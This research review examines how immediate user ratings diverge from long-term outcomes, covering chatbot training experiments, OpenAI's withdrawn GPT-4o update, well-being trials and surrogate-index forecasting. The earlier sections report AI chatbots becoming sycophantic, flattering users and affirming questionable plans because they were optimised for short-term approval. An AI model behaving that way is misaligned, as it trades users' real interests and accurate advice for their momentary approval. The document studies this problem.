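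To check the results on people, the researchers recruited 200 participants online and assigned half to each of the two chatbots. In ten shopping scenarios, participants asked about products, chose whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
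|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were practically the same. These ratings were significantly correlated with people's utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. Immediate ratings were therefore informative about utility only for the chatbot that had not been trained on them.

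In this experiment the "late" outcome arrived within about five minutes, and nobody spent their own money. The chatbots were small models, long since surpassed, and the catalogues were invented. Shopping is also an unusually favourable case for hindsight, because the requirement is fixed in advance and the outcome is a matter of fact. Simulated customers supplied all the training feedback. However, in a separate check with 30 participants for each of ten scenarios, the majority always preferred the same shop as the simulated evaluator, and the evaluator's purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

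Training on shopping conversations affected other tasks too. On one standard test of hallucination (invented or false content), where higher scores are better, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. On another, which asks the model to spot invented content, training on immediate feedback lowered accuracy from 0.57 to 0.50 on question answering and from 0.58 to 0.51 on summaries, while training with hindsight raised it by only 0.01 and 0.02.

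### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users without good reason. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

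OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory and the use of fresher data, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

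Before the launch, the standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company trusted the positive test results over the testers' impressions, and now calls that the wrong decision.

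An A/B test that measures thumbs-ups and usage cannot easily detect flattery, because flattery raises both. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

The episode shows that a flattering model can pass a large company's ordinary checks, but not how much it harmed users. OpenAI reversed the update within days because the behaviour was visibly bad, and did not report any measured effect on people's later decisions or well-being. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the change in behaviour came from the thumbs data, because the update changed several things at once.

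### Studies that measured people early and late

The clearest case of an early gain followed by a later loss comes from education. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes, with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, to different kinds of help with math practice. Students who used an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4 scored 48% better on the practice problems than students who had only their books and notes, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. A second version, which gave hints that teachers helped write and withheld full answers, raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same as without AI.

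Students who used the ordinary version did not think they had learned less, so their ratings would not have revealed the loss. The exam came in the same lesson as the practice, so the experiment measured how much students took in that day, not what they remembered months later. The contrast between the two versions shows that the loss depended on how the chatbot helped.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of personal advice from chatbots with 1,364 American adults. Participants in three of the groups each held 12 conversations with versions of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to affirm the user's views, stay neutral or challenge them. A fourth group had no chatbot. The conversations were about questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement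 might do harm.

After each session, people with the affirming chatbot felt better and more understood than people with the neutral one, found the conversation more helpful, and were more inclined to act on the advice. Over the three weeks, the affirming chatbot's users reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), a small effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. They were also more willing to ask the chatbot for advice instead of friends and family, though they still slightly preferred people.

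The affirming chatbot had no detectable effect on most of the other late outcomes, including how understood people felt by others, their intellectual humility, whether they rated themselves above average, and the time they spent with other people. Three of these four were among the trial's four primary outcomes, while satisfaction with social life was exploratory. The drop in satisfaction is therefore plausible evidence of later harm, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

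A British trial separated how much people enjoyed a chatbot from how much they became attached to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 adults to five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They varied the warmth by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity, which users can't undo by asking for a different tone. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

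In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead was 4 points, partly because they tired of the warm versions and partly because they came to like the cold ones more. At that rate, the gap would have closed after about 11 more sessions, though such effects often level off. Like the gain from Pinterest's badges, the effect shrank but did not reverse. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated the later appeal of warmth almost threefold but still picked the version that people found more engaging after a month.

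Meanwhile, participants grew more attached. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month in every group, and rose more steeply with the warm versions. People who had used the warm versions were also about 6 points out of 100 more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants grew more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person follows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one.

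None of this showed up in mental health. The difference between users of the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals exclude all but small average effects over a month, in either direction, but not serious harm to a few vulnerable people or harm that takes a year to appear.

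One conversation can influence what people do without changing how they feel weeks later. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with health, work or relationships or, in the control group, about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, while 60% of the hobby group had followed some suggestion.

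People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who discussed hobbies, by 0.09 on the researchers' combined well-being score. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. In every group, between 6% and 8% of participants developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above the usual screening threshold, so the advice did not raise that rate. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and an extra filter removed potentially harmful replies, so it cannot show how unfiltered advice compares with no advice.

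Heavy users are the most likely to suffer late effects, but trials cannot easily assign heavy use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomised trial with 981 participants, compared text with two kinds of voice, and personal with non-personal conversation. In the weekly results, none of these had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent, even after adjusting for their earlier loneliness and dependence. But they chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the longer conversations.

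Few researchers have asked people to rate the same answer twice. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks for a rating after a conversation and again when a related event occurs, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 follow-up ratings. When they revised their trust in an answer, they mostly lowered it (p = 0.045), often after checking other sources. Because the sample is so small, the study mainly demonstrates a method.

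### The case for "alignment myopia"

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, call the reliance on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". They argue that it gives users convenience, comfort and confidence now but may later harm their thinking skills, relationships, emotional resilience and sense of control over their lives. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar argument about personal advice. They want every provider to offer at least one optional mode that developers design and test for long-term well-being.

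The argument is that training on immediate feedback makes chatbots more pleasing than they should be, and that this harms users later. Liang and colleagues' experiments support the first claim, as does OpenAI's account, though less cleanly. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial supports the second, but the effect was small and on one exploratory outcome. None of these studies tested both claims together by training one chatbot on early ratings and another on late ones, then following real users for weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues produced flattery with instructions, and Kirk and colleagues produced warmth by altering the model's activity, so their trials test the effects of these behaviours but not whether training on immediate feedback causes them.

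There is some evidence for several of the late costs that Denton and colleagues list. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who were more productive with AI at first but gradually lost expertise, and studies in which students learned less with unrestricted AI. These costs come from handing work over, so they could occur with any capable assistant, however its developers trained it. For example, a chatbot that never flattered anyone could still do a student's homework. Training on immediate feedback may contribute because students who want to finish quickly will probably rate full answers above hints, but the tutoring experiment did not test this.

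The evidence about relationships is more mixed. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), which both papers cite, found that flattery can make people less willing to repair a conflict, but it measured their intentions after the conversation, not what happened to the relationship. *Tailored to you* (2026) also cites it as evidence that chatbot advice can change how people feel about others. However, Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one in a separate study of 1,099 people and found that a single affirming conversation about a conflict did not increase blame of the other person or reduce the ability to see their side. The choice of comparison may explain the difference, since a neutral chatbot pushes back less than one that questions the user.

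Claims about the effects on society as a whole are mostly conjecture. Denton and colleagues suggest that people who turn to chatbots for comfort may lose shared ways of coping with public crises, and they report other researchers' speculation that people who learn less will contribute less to common knowledge. None of the studies they describe measured either outcome, and a trial that randomises individuals would miss both.

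Their main analogy is with recommender systems, which were optimised for clicks until platforms found that clicks diverged from users' longer-term interests. Platform experience supports this for clickbait, but specialists who run long platform experiments think short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. The analogy better supports another point Denton and colleagues make, that platforms responded mainly by optimising retention, which is also a behavioural measure. Some have tried to build measures of well-being from users' direct feedback, but how to measure and optimise well-being remains an open problem. A chatbot company that tries to reward "long-term satisfaction" could likewise end up optimising for subscription renewals.

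Anderson and colleagues cite a trial by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that people follow AI advice without becoming happier. The trial found no lasting gain or loss compared with a chat about hobbies, and the advice made people feel worse at first, so it is not a case of immediate pleasure followed by harm. Anderson and colleagues also draw on press reports of users whose delusions grew over weeks of agreeable conversation, some of whom ended up in hospital or jail. Those harms are late and severe, but such reports cannot show how often they happen or whether a differently trained chatbot would have prevented them.

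### When immediate ratings are good enough

Immediate ratings often measure real help. Anderson and colleagues accept that preference training works well when success is immediately visible, such as when code runs or an explanation makes sense, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer who discarded these signals would lose much of what makes chatbots useful.

The question evaluators are asked may also matter. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found warm versions more engaging but not more helpful, and their judgements of helpfulness hardly changed over the month. Asking about helpfulness instead of enjoyment might remove some of the bias. But participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial did rate the affirming chatbot as more helpful, session after session. One possible reason for the difference is that people can easily tell friendliness from usefulness,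 whereas agreement with their plans feels like good advice.

### Who decides what is good for the user?

If a measure of long-term welfare replaces immediate ratings, someone has to choose that measure. In the shopping experiment, the customer chose it by naming a required feature before the conversation began. No such agreed test exists for advice about leaving a partner. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that standards of well-being differ between people and cultures, and that a company could override what users want in favor of what it considers good for them. A user who finds a chatbot easier to talk to than their relatives may be right about that.

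Anderson and colleagues try to avoid this by letting users choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them. An assistant that challenges users would have to explain its objections and accept being overruled. They warn that heavy-handed guidance tends to provoke resistance. But the people who would gain most from a challenge may not choose one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. But nearly half chose otherwise, and the conversations lasted only three turns each, with no explanation of what each style was for.

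Asking users later seems to respect their judgement more than using a company's definition of welfare would. This works for a television, because weeks of conversation don't change whether the set has 8K, but it works less well for companionship. Four weeks with a warm chatbot made people want more of it, while a single conversation had no such effect a month later. A survey of those participants at the end of the month would have measured their preferences and, in part, the chatbot's effect on them.

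## How can disagreement be detected before the long-term outcome arrives?

Asking people again after they have seen the outcome is sounder than asking them straight away, but a company that changes its feed or chatbot every week has to decide before the outcome arrives. It can use early measures to forecast the long-term outcome, and judge how far to trust these forecasts by testing them on past changes whose long-term outcomes it already knows.

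### The surrogate index

Suppose the video service tries a new ranking on a random half of its subscribers. After two weeks, they use the app on 0.5 more days a week than the others but have finished 0.5 fewer series. In past records, each extra day of use goes with a renewal rate 4 percentage points higher, among people who finish equally many series. Each finished series goes with a rate 6 points higher, among people with equal days of use. The forecast effect on renewal is therefore

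0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 point.

A manager who looked only at days of use would have launched the ranking.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the general method. It needs two sets of data. The new experiment records who got the change and the early measures S, but not the late outcome Y. The past data record S and Y for people outside the experiment. Both include background characteristics X, such as age. The surrogate index is the average late outcome in the past data among people with given early measures and background:

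μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, past data].

Every person in the new experiment then gets a predicted outcome μ(S, X), and in a randomised experiment the forecast effect is

(average of μ(S, X) with the change) − (average of μ(S, X) without it).

This equals the true average effect if three assumptions hold:

1. No hidden confounding of the change. Nothing unrecorded affects both who gets the change and how they fare. A coin flip guarantees this. A service that gave the new ranking only to people who had installed an update would be comparing keen users with the rest.
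2. Surrogacy. S and X together meet Prentice's criterion, so the early measures carry the whole effect. It fails if the change also works by another path, as the annoying emails did. It also fails if something like free time drives both early and late behaviour, in which case the index overestimates long-term effects, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024).
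3. Comparability. People with the same S and X have the same late outcomes in the past data as in the new experiment. This fails if, for example, a cheaper rival has appeared since, and six hours of viewing a week no longer predicts the same renewal rate.

Athey and colleagues also derive the size of the error when an assumption fails. In an evenly split experiment, let ρ(s) be the share of people with early measures s who got the change. If only surrogacy fails, the true effect differs from the forecast by

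E[(leftover effect at S) × 4ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S))],

where the leftover effect is the difference in late outcome between people with and without the change who have the same early measures. If only comparability fails, the difference is

E[(gap at S) × 4(ρ(S) − ½)],

where the gap is how far the late outcomes of people with measures S have moved from those in the past data. Since ρ(S) averages ½, a gap that is the same for everyone contributes nothing. A rival that lowers every subscriber's renewal rate by 3 points lowers it in both groups, and the forecast effect stays correct. A rival that mostly attracts heavy viewers does bias the forecast, if the change affects how much people view.

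The two data sets alone can't reveal such failures, because nobody in them has both a treatment and a late outcome recorded. Athey and colleagues recommend using several early measures to make surrogacy more plausible. Clicks may predict purchases well in data from informative advertisements, but a clickbait advertisement raises clicks without raising interest in the product. An index that also includes time spent on the seller's website would reduce the error.

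### A test on nine years of employment records

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian programme of the late 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a randomised trial compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 who were not eligible for its services. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. They set these late results aside and built the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring which of them had been in the programme. They then used the index to forecast the Riverside effect from the first few quarters of the trial.

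| Quarters of Riverside data used | Effect on employment so far (points) | Surrogate index forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. After six quarters, the index was within half a point of the nine-year result, while the effect measured to date was almost double the nine-year result. The measured effect took more than 25 quarters to come within two standard errors of the nine-year result.

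With one quarter of data, surrogacy clearly failed, because participants went on to work 5.2 points more than non-participants with the same early records. With six quarters, this difference was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Comparability failed even then, since people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early records. The forecast was still good, perhaps because much of that gap was common to participants and non-participants and cancelled out.

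Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data would have allowed any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The estimate therefore depends mostly on that assumption, and evidence for it has to come from other studies. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that the next job programme could use the six-quarter index with some confidence.

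### Why the early value is hard to beat

The middle column of the table is the autosurrogate forecast, which uses the early effect as the estimate of the later one. Analysts sometimes multiply the early effect by a conversion factor. Here the forecast was badly wrong about the size of the effect but had the right sign from the first quarter. A government willing to fund any programme that raised employment would therefore have decided correctly within three months. If it needed a gain of at least 8 points to justify the cost, it would have funded the programme by mistake after six quarters, which using the index would have prevented.

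Sigerson and colleagues report that platform specialists broadly agree it is often hard to improve on an autosurrogate. One reason is that the specialists mostly check whether the forecast leads to the same launch decision as the late result, which is easier than estimating the size of the effect. The late metric may also include the early one, as in Zhang and colleagues' 63-day averages, where early and late results agreed so often that a more elaborate index had little room to improve.

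An autosurrogate is also easy to explain. When an index built from hundreds of variables falls, a product manager may stop trusting it if nobody can say why. The specialists were generally sceptical of such indices.

They named four situations in which an autosurrogate can do badly:

- The late metric has no early version. Nobody can measure monthly active users in a one-week test.
- The outcome is a rare event. Few people book a holiday during a test, so a travel site needs other signs that they intend to.
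- Revenue and engagement pull in opposite directions in the short term, so early revenue is a poor guide to later revenue.
- The product is new or has changed radically.

### The Pandora experiment

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month experiment at Pandora, an American internet radio service, on how listeners respond to advertisements. It ran from June 2014 to April 2016, long enough to compare early effects with late ones, and covered almost 35 million listeners. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, got three, four or six breaks an hour, with one advertisement per break, two, or alternately one and two. A control group of 10% kept the usual schedule. Listeners stayed in the same group throughout, and new listeners were assigned to groups at random. Pandora phased the changes in over six weeks to avoid startling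 listeners.

Pandora often had no suitable advertisement to fill a slot, and it changed the schedule only in its mobile apps, which accounted for about 80% of listening. The heaviest schedule therefore delivered 5.0 advertisements an hour instead of the planned twelve, and the lightest delivered 2.7 instead of three.

In the final month, listeners on the heaviest advertising schedule listened 2.9% less than the control group, and those on the lightest listened 1.8% more. One additional advertisement an hour reduced listening by 2.1% and the number of active days by 1.9%. Most of the loss came from people opening the app on fewer days or leaving altogether, and about 18% came from shorter listening on the days they used it.

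A 1% increase in advertising lowered listening by about 0.02% at the start and by 0.07% at the end. The effect grew for more than a year and levelled off after 12 to 15 months, so a test of a month or two would have found the right sign but about a third of the eventual effect.

That error might not have changed the decision. One more advertisement an hour increases advertising by about 28%. If every extra advertisement had sold at the usual price, advertising revenue would have risen by about 27% according to the early estimate and 25% according to the late one. Goli and colleagues don't give the real calculation because their agreement with Pandora bars them from discussing costs and benefits.

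*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which the effect of the same kind of change took more than a year to stabilise for listening but less than six months for subscriptions. A test that stopped after six months would catch nearly all of the gain in subscriptions but miss part of the loss in listening.

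Goli and colleagues then asked whether Pandora could have learned the same things without an experiment. They applied standard methods for estimating causal effects from observational data to the 18 million listeners in the control group, who had heard different amounts of advertising for ordinary commercial reasons.

| Method | Effect of one more advertisement an hour on listening | Effect on active days |
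|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and earlier behaviour | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Instrumental variable | −11.5% | −8.9% |
| Same listeners before the experiment and 20 months later | −6.6% | −2.4% |

The instrumental-variable method uses only the differences in advertising that come from an outside source, here advertisers' demand for people of a given age in a given city. The instrument easily passed the usual test of strength, but the method gave the worst estimate. The last method came close to the experiment's result for active days, which was −2.1% among the listeners that method covered (the result for listening was −2.3%). But the method used a 20-month gap, which the researchers chose only because the experiment had shown how long the effects took.

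Goli and colleagues suspect that a main cause of the bias is that advertisers pay for each person to hear a message at most a few times a day. People who listen for many hours therefore use up the advertisements available to them and hear fewer per hour. In the records, this looks as if advertising drives listeners away.

In the experiment, one more advertisement an hour raised the share of listeners with a paid, advertisement-free subscription by 0.14 percentage points, but the observational records wrongly suggested that more advertising lowered it. Either result would have made economic sense, since people may pay to escape advertisements or may lose the habit of listening before they consider paying. Some of the observational estimates also implied that longer breaks increase listening.

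These methods estimated the effect of advertising, not the link between an early measure and a late one, so they don't test the surrogate index directly. But an index built from ordinary records also relies on comparing people who differ in unrecorded ways, and Sigerson and colleagues cite Pandora as a reason to expect bias. The specialists still thought a biased index could inform decisions. Two of their organisations use one and found that launch decisions based on it agreed closely with those based on late outcomes.

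### Learning from many past experiments

A platform with many completed experiments can use their results instead of comparing people who chose how much to watch. It can plot each experiment as a point, with the effect on weekly return on one axis and the effect on renewal on the other. The slope of a line through these points may not show how much a given increase in weekly return would raise renewal.

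However, a measured effect is a true effect plus chance error, and the errors in the two metrics are related because they come from the same people. If the group that gets the change happens to include more keen users, it will show higher return and higher renewal even if the change does nothing. The slope of the line is

(covariance of true effects + covariance of errors) / (variance of true effects on the early metric + variance of its errors).

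Suppose no change in the archive has any effect, and the errors in the two metrics have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6. The terms for true effects are then zero, so the slope is 0.6. An analyst would wrongly conclude that each point of return brings 0.6 points of renewal. Running more experiments would only estimate this misleading slope more precisely. Larger experiments wouldn't change the slope in this case either, because both error terms shrink in proportion.

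The errors can also hide a real conflict. Suppose true effects on return have a variance of 1, and each one-point gain in return lowers renewal by 0.5 points. If the errors in the two metrics each have a variance of 4 and again have a correlation of 0.6, their covariance is 2.4. The slope estimated from the archive is then (−0.5 + 2.4) / (1 + 4) = 0.38, which wrongly suggests that raising return also raises renewal. With ten times as many users in each experiment, the slope would be (−0.5 + 0.24) / (1 + 0.4) = −0.19, which has the right sign but is still closer to zero than the true −0.5.

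Splitting each experiment solves this. The analyst randomly divides the users of every experiment into halves A and B, keeping people with and without the change in each. Both halves have the same true effects, but their errors are independent because they contain different people. Bibaut and colleagues give the resulting estimate, where each sum runs over all experiments and effects are measured from their average:

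slope = Σ(effect on return in A × effect on renewal in B) / Σ(effect on return in A × effect on return in B).

In the example, the error variances double to 8 in each half, but the errors average out of both products. The numerator averages −0.5 and the denominator 1, which gives the correct slope of −0.5. An ordinary regression of the effects in B on the effects in A would also have the right sign, but the error variance would raise its denominator from 1 to 9, so its slope would be about −0.06.

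If no change in the archive has any effect, that ordinary regression correctly gives a slope of about zero, while the formula divides one near-zero number by another and gives erratic results. Bibaut and colleagues therefore require the experiments to move the early metric by some minimum amount on average. Splitting removes only chance error, so if past changes that raised return also tended to annoy people in some other way, the slope still includes the effect of that annoyance.

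Sigerson and colleagues list other remedies, each with a drawback. A platform can run larger experiments if it has enough users, or drop noisy metrics and risk dropping one that matters. It can use only the experiments with the strongest effects and hope that weaker ones show the same relationship, or estimate the error covariance and subtract it. None of these makes up for a small archive of experiments. An index with ten components needs at least ten long experiments, and many organisations have too few.

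Removing the shared error can even make the choice of metric less reliable. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, used 262 experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, to rank 69 candidate stand-ins for its slow main metric. Suppose candidate A has a true covariance with the main metric of 1.0 and an error covariance of 1.0, while candidate B has 0.8 and 0.4. The raw covariances are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the errors leaves 1.0 and 0.8, which keeps the correct order but shrinks the gap to 0.2 without reducing the noise. The corrected ranking therefore needs sixteen times as many experiments to be as reliable as the raw one.

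This happens because metrics that were correlated across customers also tended to move together in response to Zalando's changes. In simulations modelled on the archive, the raw figures gave the correct order for 82% of pairs of candidates, compared with 64% for the correction that removed the shared error most aggressively. A mild correction that left the shared error in place did best, at 85%. Only about a tenth of the variation in Zalando's measured effects on the main metric was real, and the result could differ for a company with better data. If the changes in an archive often improve one metric at the expense of the other, as clickbait does, the shared error is misleading and should be removed. Provenzano recommends comparing the halves of past experiments to see which case applies.

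### Checks that can give a warning

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a forecast requires at least some long experiments. The most direct is a long-running holdout. The service records its forecast after two weeks, launches the change to everyone outside the holdout, and compares the forecast with the actual difference between the two groups as the months pass. Even a few comparisons can show whether forecasts are badly wrong.

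Disagreement can show up in intermediate outcomes before the final outcome arrives. Athey and colleagues suggest using intermediate outcomes to test an index. If the two-week measures can't account for a change's effect on return after three months, there is little reason to trust them to predict renewal after a year. A holdout also shows whether an effect is still growing, as it did for a year at Pandora.

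Holdouts have to be large to detect modest harm. A service needs about 150,000 subscribers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the renewal rate from 60% to 59.5% at the usual significance level. Holdouts that test many accumulated changes together, like Spotify's, can show that the product as a whole is doing worse than forecast, but not which feature is responsible.

A company with completed long experiments can check whether early and late data would have led to the same launch decisions, as Netflix did with 200 experiments. The disagreements that matter most are launches that the late data would have reversed. Provenzano found that such checks can overstate the gain when they use the same customers for both the early decision and the late result. The gain from choosing changes by the uncorrected method appeared to be 0.562 with the same customers, but 0.249 with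 different ones. A group of customers that does well by chance makes a change look good both early and late, so the check should use half of the users to make the decision and the other half to evaluate it.

Placebo experiments show how much of an apparent relation between an early metric and a late one is due to chance. The analyst takes the users of a real experiment and randomly relabels them as having had the change or not, so the two groups differ only by chance. The analyst then calculates the "effects" on both metrics, repeats this for many experiments, and plots the results. Sigerson and colleagues note that such plots show strong relations between almost any two metrics. If the real experiments form the same pattern as the placebos, they provide no evidence that the early metric predicts the late one.

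The remaining check estimates the probability that a new change will harm the goal despite improving the surrogate. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe how to calculate this probability and the surrogate improvement needed to keep it below a chosen level. Suppose that, across past experiments, true effects on weekly return and on renewal both average zero, have a standard deviation of 1 point, and have a correlation of 0.8. If a new experiment shows a 1-point gain in return, measured without error, the chance that the change lowers renewal is 9%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a gain of at least 1.2 points. If the measurement error is as large as the real variation between experiments, the chance of harm after a 1-point gain is 31%, and the 5% level requires a gain of 3.4 points.

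This calculation assumes that effects follow a bell curve and that early and late measures are related by straight lines. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, drop the straight lines. They use completed studies that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new study that measured only the surrogate:

1. For people with the treatment and people without it, fit a curve that relates the surrogate to the outcome across the completed studies, and estimate how far the curves of single studies stray from it.
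2. For each group in the new study, draw a random curve that strays by a typical amount, and use it to simulate outcomes from the surrogate values.
3. Record the difference between the average simulated outcomes of the two groups.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and count the share of runs in which the treatment does harm.

They call this share the "resilience probability", although a high value is bad. In simulations with ten completed studies of 100 people per group, the method's average estimates were 0.57, 0.76, 0.48, 0.03 and 0.08, compared with true probabilities of 0.59, 0.77, 0.51, 0.03 and 0.08. The estimates depend heavily on fitting the right shape of curve. In one case, fitting straight lines to curved data gave an estimate of 0.84 when the true probability was 0.08.

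They also applied the method to trials that compared two schizophrenia drugs, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study. The surrogate was an 18-item symptom scale and the outcome was a 30-item one. For one psychiatrist, the newer drug had looked better on the short scale and worse on the long one, and the method estimated the probability of harm at 0.15. For another, whose patients improved on both scales, the estimate was 0.02. The method gave the higher probability to the case where the scales conflicted, but the standard errors of 0.345 and 0.308 are too large to distinguish the two estimates. Some psychiatrists had as few as six patients per group, and the apparent conflict between the scales may have been chance. The short scale was also quicker to administer than the long one but not available earlier, so the example provides little evidence about forecasting over years.

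### Where forecasts stop working

The workshop's specialists generally agreed that a surrogate index works well only among similar experiments, and that one learned from notifications could be very misleading about ranking. Conversion factors have the same weakness. Multiplying the early effect by about 0.36 would have been right for Pinterest's badges, whose effect shrank over time, but Pandora's advertising would have needed a factor of about 3. One participant thought that broadly defined metrics could serve several kinds of change. Asking which changes work through the same mechanism may reconcile these views.

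An index can also be good for one date and poor for another. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (dos Santos and Parast, 2026) shows that a measure can capture most of a treatment's effect at some times and little of it at others, and provides a test for this. If a change is permanent, such as a new ranking, it keeps affecting subscribers after the test ends, in ways that the first two weeks may not reveal. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) addresses this with a method that forecasts over successive periods and tracks who is still receiving the change. It outperformed existing methods on two experiments at the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users. Other methods relax the assumptions. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) allows for hidden common causes, and *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026)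 pools many experiments because the usual assumptions may fail in common settings.

A forecast can have a narrow confidence interval and still be wrong. Predicted outcomes vary less from person to person than real ones, so an index produces smaller standard errors. If the early measures explain 4% of the variation in renewal, the standard error of the forecast effect is only a fifth of what it would be for renewal itself, provided that the past data are plentiful. Measures that explain less therefore make the forecast look more certain. In the Riverside data, the index based on one quarter had a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.7 points, but the true effect was 6.4. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for failures of surrogacy or comparability. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a precise forecast that later proves wrong can destroy trust in the whole method.

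Finally, people who know the metric can break its relation to the long-term outcome. A participant at the workshop gave an example. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that raised activity on day 7 also raised it on day 60, because both reflected a better product. A team could raise its score by sending everyone a notification every seven days. This would increase activity on day 7, and therefore the forecast for day 60, without improving the product. Data from the past experiments would not reveal the error, because none of them tested this tactic. Detecting it would take a holdout that included the notifications and ran for two months.

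## Which metric should decide when both are measured and they conflict?

Some experiments measure the outcome the company cares about, but too noisily to show whether it improved. Suppose the video service bills monthly and tests a new ranking for a month. Weekly return rises by 2 points, give or take 0.5, while renewal falls by 0.3 points, give or take 1. The fall in renewal may be chance, or it may be an instance of the surrogate paradox. A manager who looks only at renewal will learn almost nothing from most tests, but relying only on weekly return will eventually lead them to launch something that drives subscribers away.

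### Sensitivity and alignment

A metric is sensitive if real changes to the system affect it enough to stand out from chance variation, and aligned if its true effects move with those on the goal. Metrics that are strong on one of these properties tend to be weak on the other. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* compares 70 metrics over more than 300 experiments on a large recommender, with daily active users as the long-term goal. It measures sensitivity by how often a metric changed by a statistically significant amount, and alignment by the correlation between the metric's early effects and the later effects on the goal. The early value of daily active users was the best aligned of all the metrics and the least sensitive.

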